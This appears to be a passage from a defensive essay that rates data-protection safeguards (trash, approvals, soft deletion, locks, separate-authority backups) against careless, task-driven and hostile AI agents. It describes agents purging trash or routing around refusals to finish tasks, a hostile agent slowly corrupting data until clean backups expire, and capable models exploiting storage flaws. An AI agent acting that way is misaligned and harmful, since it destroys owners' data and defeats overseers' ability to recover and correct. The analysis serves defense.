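The ratings below are judgments based on how each practice works, since there seems to be no experiment that compares them all.

| Practice | Who can defeat or weaken it | Careless agent | Task-driven agent | Hostile agent |
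|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | The agent | Often help | Fail when they obstruct the task | Fail |
| Confirmation the agent can answer | The agent | Helps if the agent pauses to ask | Fails | Fails |
| Trash the agent can purge | The agent | Works | Fails if purging helps the task | Fails |
| Undo in the agent's software | Whoever can alter the saved copies or bypass the software | Works for the effects it records | Works if the agent has no other route | Weak against unrecorded effects |
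| Approval by a person on a separate device | Whoever sets the approval rules | Works if the person pays attention | Works if the agent has no other route | Weak against requests that look harmless |
| Narrow permissions and caps | Whoever issues credentials and sets the caps | Limit the loss | Limit the loss if no broader credential is in reach | Limit the rate, but losses add up |
| Soft deletion with a protected window | Whoever controls the retention setting | Works if someone notices in time | Works if someone notices in time | Works only if someone notices in time, which the agent may try to prevent |
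| Delay with a protected clock | Whoever controls the clock | Works if someone reads the notice | Works if someone reads the notice | Works if someone recognizes the danger |
| Compliance lock | Whoever can close the account | Works | Works | Works for copies made before the damage |
| Copy under separate authority | Whoever controls the second account | Works | Works | Works for copies made before the damage |

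Locks, enforced delays and copies under separate authority hold up best against an agent that does not respect them, because they work regardless of the agent's reasons. A storage service that checks today's date against the date on a lock rejects a hostile request just as it rejects a mistaken one. Written instructions are the least reliable because they work only if the agent reads, understands and follows them.

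Purgeable trash is the easiest safeguard to misjudge. It works very well against careless agents, so it may prevent more accidents than any other practice in the table. But that record doesn't show how well it works against the other two kinds of agent. A task-driven agent may empty the trash just to free storage or reuse a deleted item's name. Companies should keep such safeguards, because they are cheap and most mistakes may well be careless ones, but they shouldn't count on them when working out the worst case.

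A refusal can also lead a task-driven agent to try another way to finish its task. Madden reports that error messages in earlier versions of Prisma suggested resetting the database, while those in Prisma 8 give steps that are safe in both development and production. If a storage service refuses to purge an item, its error message could suggest a different name for the new item. This gives a task-driven agent less reason to look for a way around the refusal, though it doesn't stop an agent that means harm.

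Even the strongest practices depend on someone noticing the damage before every clean copy has expired. A hostile agent that corrupts records slowly doesn't need to break the locks on the company's backups, because if nobody notices in time, all the remaining backups will contain the damage.

### Flaws in the boundary itself

One objection is that the table overstates the protection from locks and separate accounts, since both are rules in software, and software has flaws. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and new ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The claim that "nobody can shorten the lock" then holds only while the provider's code has no flaw that the agent can find.

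This is a serious objection, and it means the first and third premises hold only with some probability. It doesn't change the order of the practices much. An agent can empty a purgeable trash folder with a documented request, but to destroy a locked backup it would have to find a flaw in a large cloud company's storage service, where the company's own engineers are looking for the same flaws.

Several barriers are better than one, but as with backups, they help much less if they share a weakness, such as a bug in the same operating system. A strong model makes it harder to assume that barriers are independent, because the same skill may get it past several of them. Google's advice to store copies on different kinds of components therefore matters more against such an agent, and a tape on a shelf offers the most separation.

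Astra scores better than GPT-5.6 Sol on destructive actions, which is some reason for calm about present models, since a model that is able to break through a boundary may not tend to do so. The scores don't fully resolve the objection, though, because the argument from recoverability was meant to work without trusting the model, and a company that relies on the model's good behavior to protect the lock is trusting it again.

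### Defenses built against human intruders

The opposite objection is that none of this is new. Security engineers have long designed defenses against attackers with valid passwords, and those defenses don't depend on whether the attacker is a person. The NCSC suggests a design that forbids destructive requests from every customer account, including those of administrators, backup programs and security scanners. Any exception needs authorization through a separate channel agreed in advance, so an attacker would have to compromise a second system. The same rule would cover an AI agent's account without any change. Mandiant similarly advises companies to use immutable storage and to separate backups from the system that manages employees' logins.

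This objection is largely right. A company that had followed both pieces of advice before installing its first agent would already have most of the protection it needs against a hostile one. But criminals who want a ransom have to announce themselves, so the victim of ransomware eventually learns of the damage. The NCSC warns that soft deletion fails if an attacker deletes all the backups and the owner doesn't notice until the recovery window has closed. An agent that corrupts data sends no ransom demand, so the data's owner is more likely to notice too late.

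Staff can treat everything an intruder did as suspect, but an agent is authorized to use the system, and its wrong changes are mixed with thousands of right ones. Its nearest human counterpart is a dishonest employee, such as the North Korean IT workers in Mandiant's figures. Half of those cases went undetected for 122 days or more, about twice the longest common soft-deletion window. The comparison is loose, because the figures measure how long the workers went undetected rather than how long any damage did. Companies can borrow locks and separate accounts from ransomware defense, but they will also have to check the agent's ordinary work regularly.
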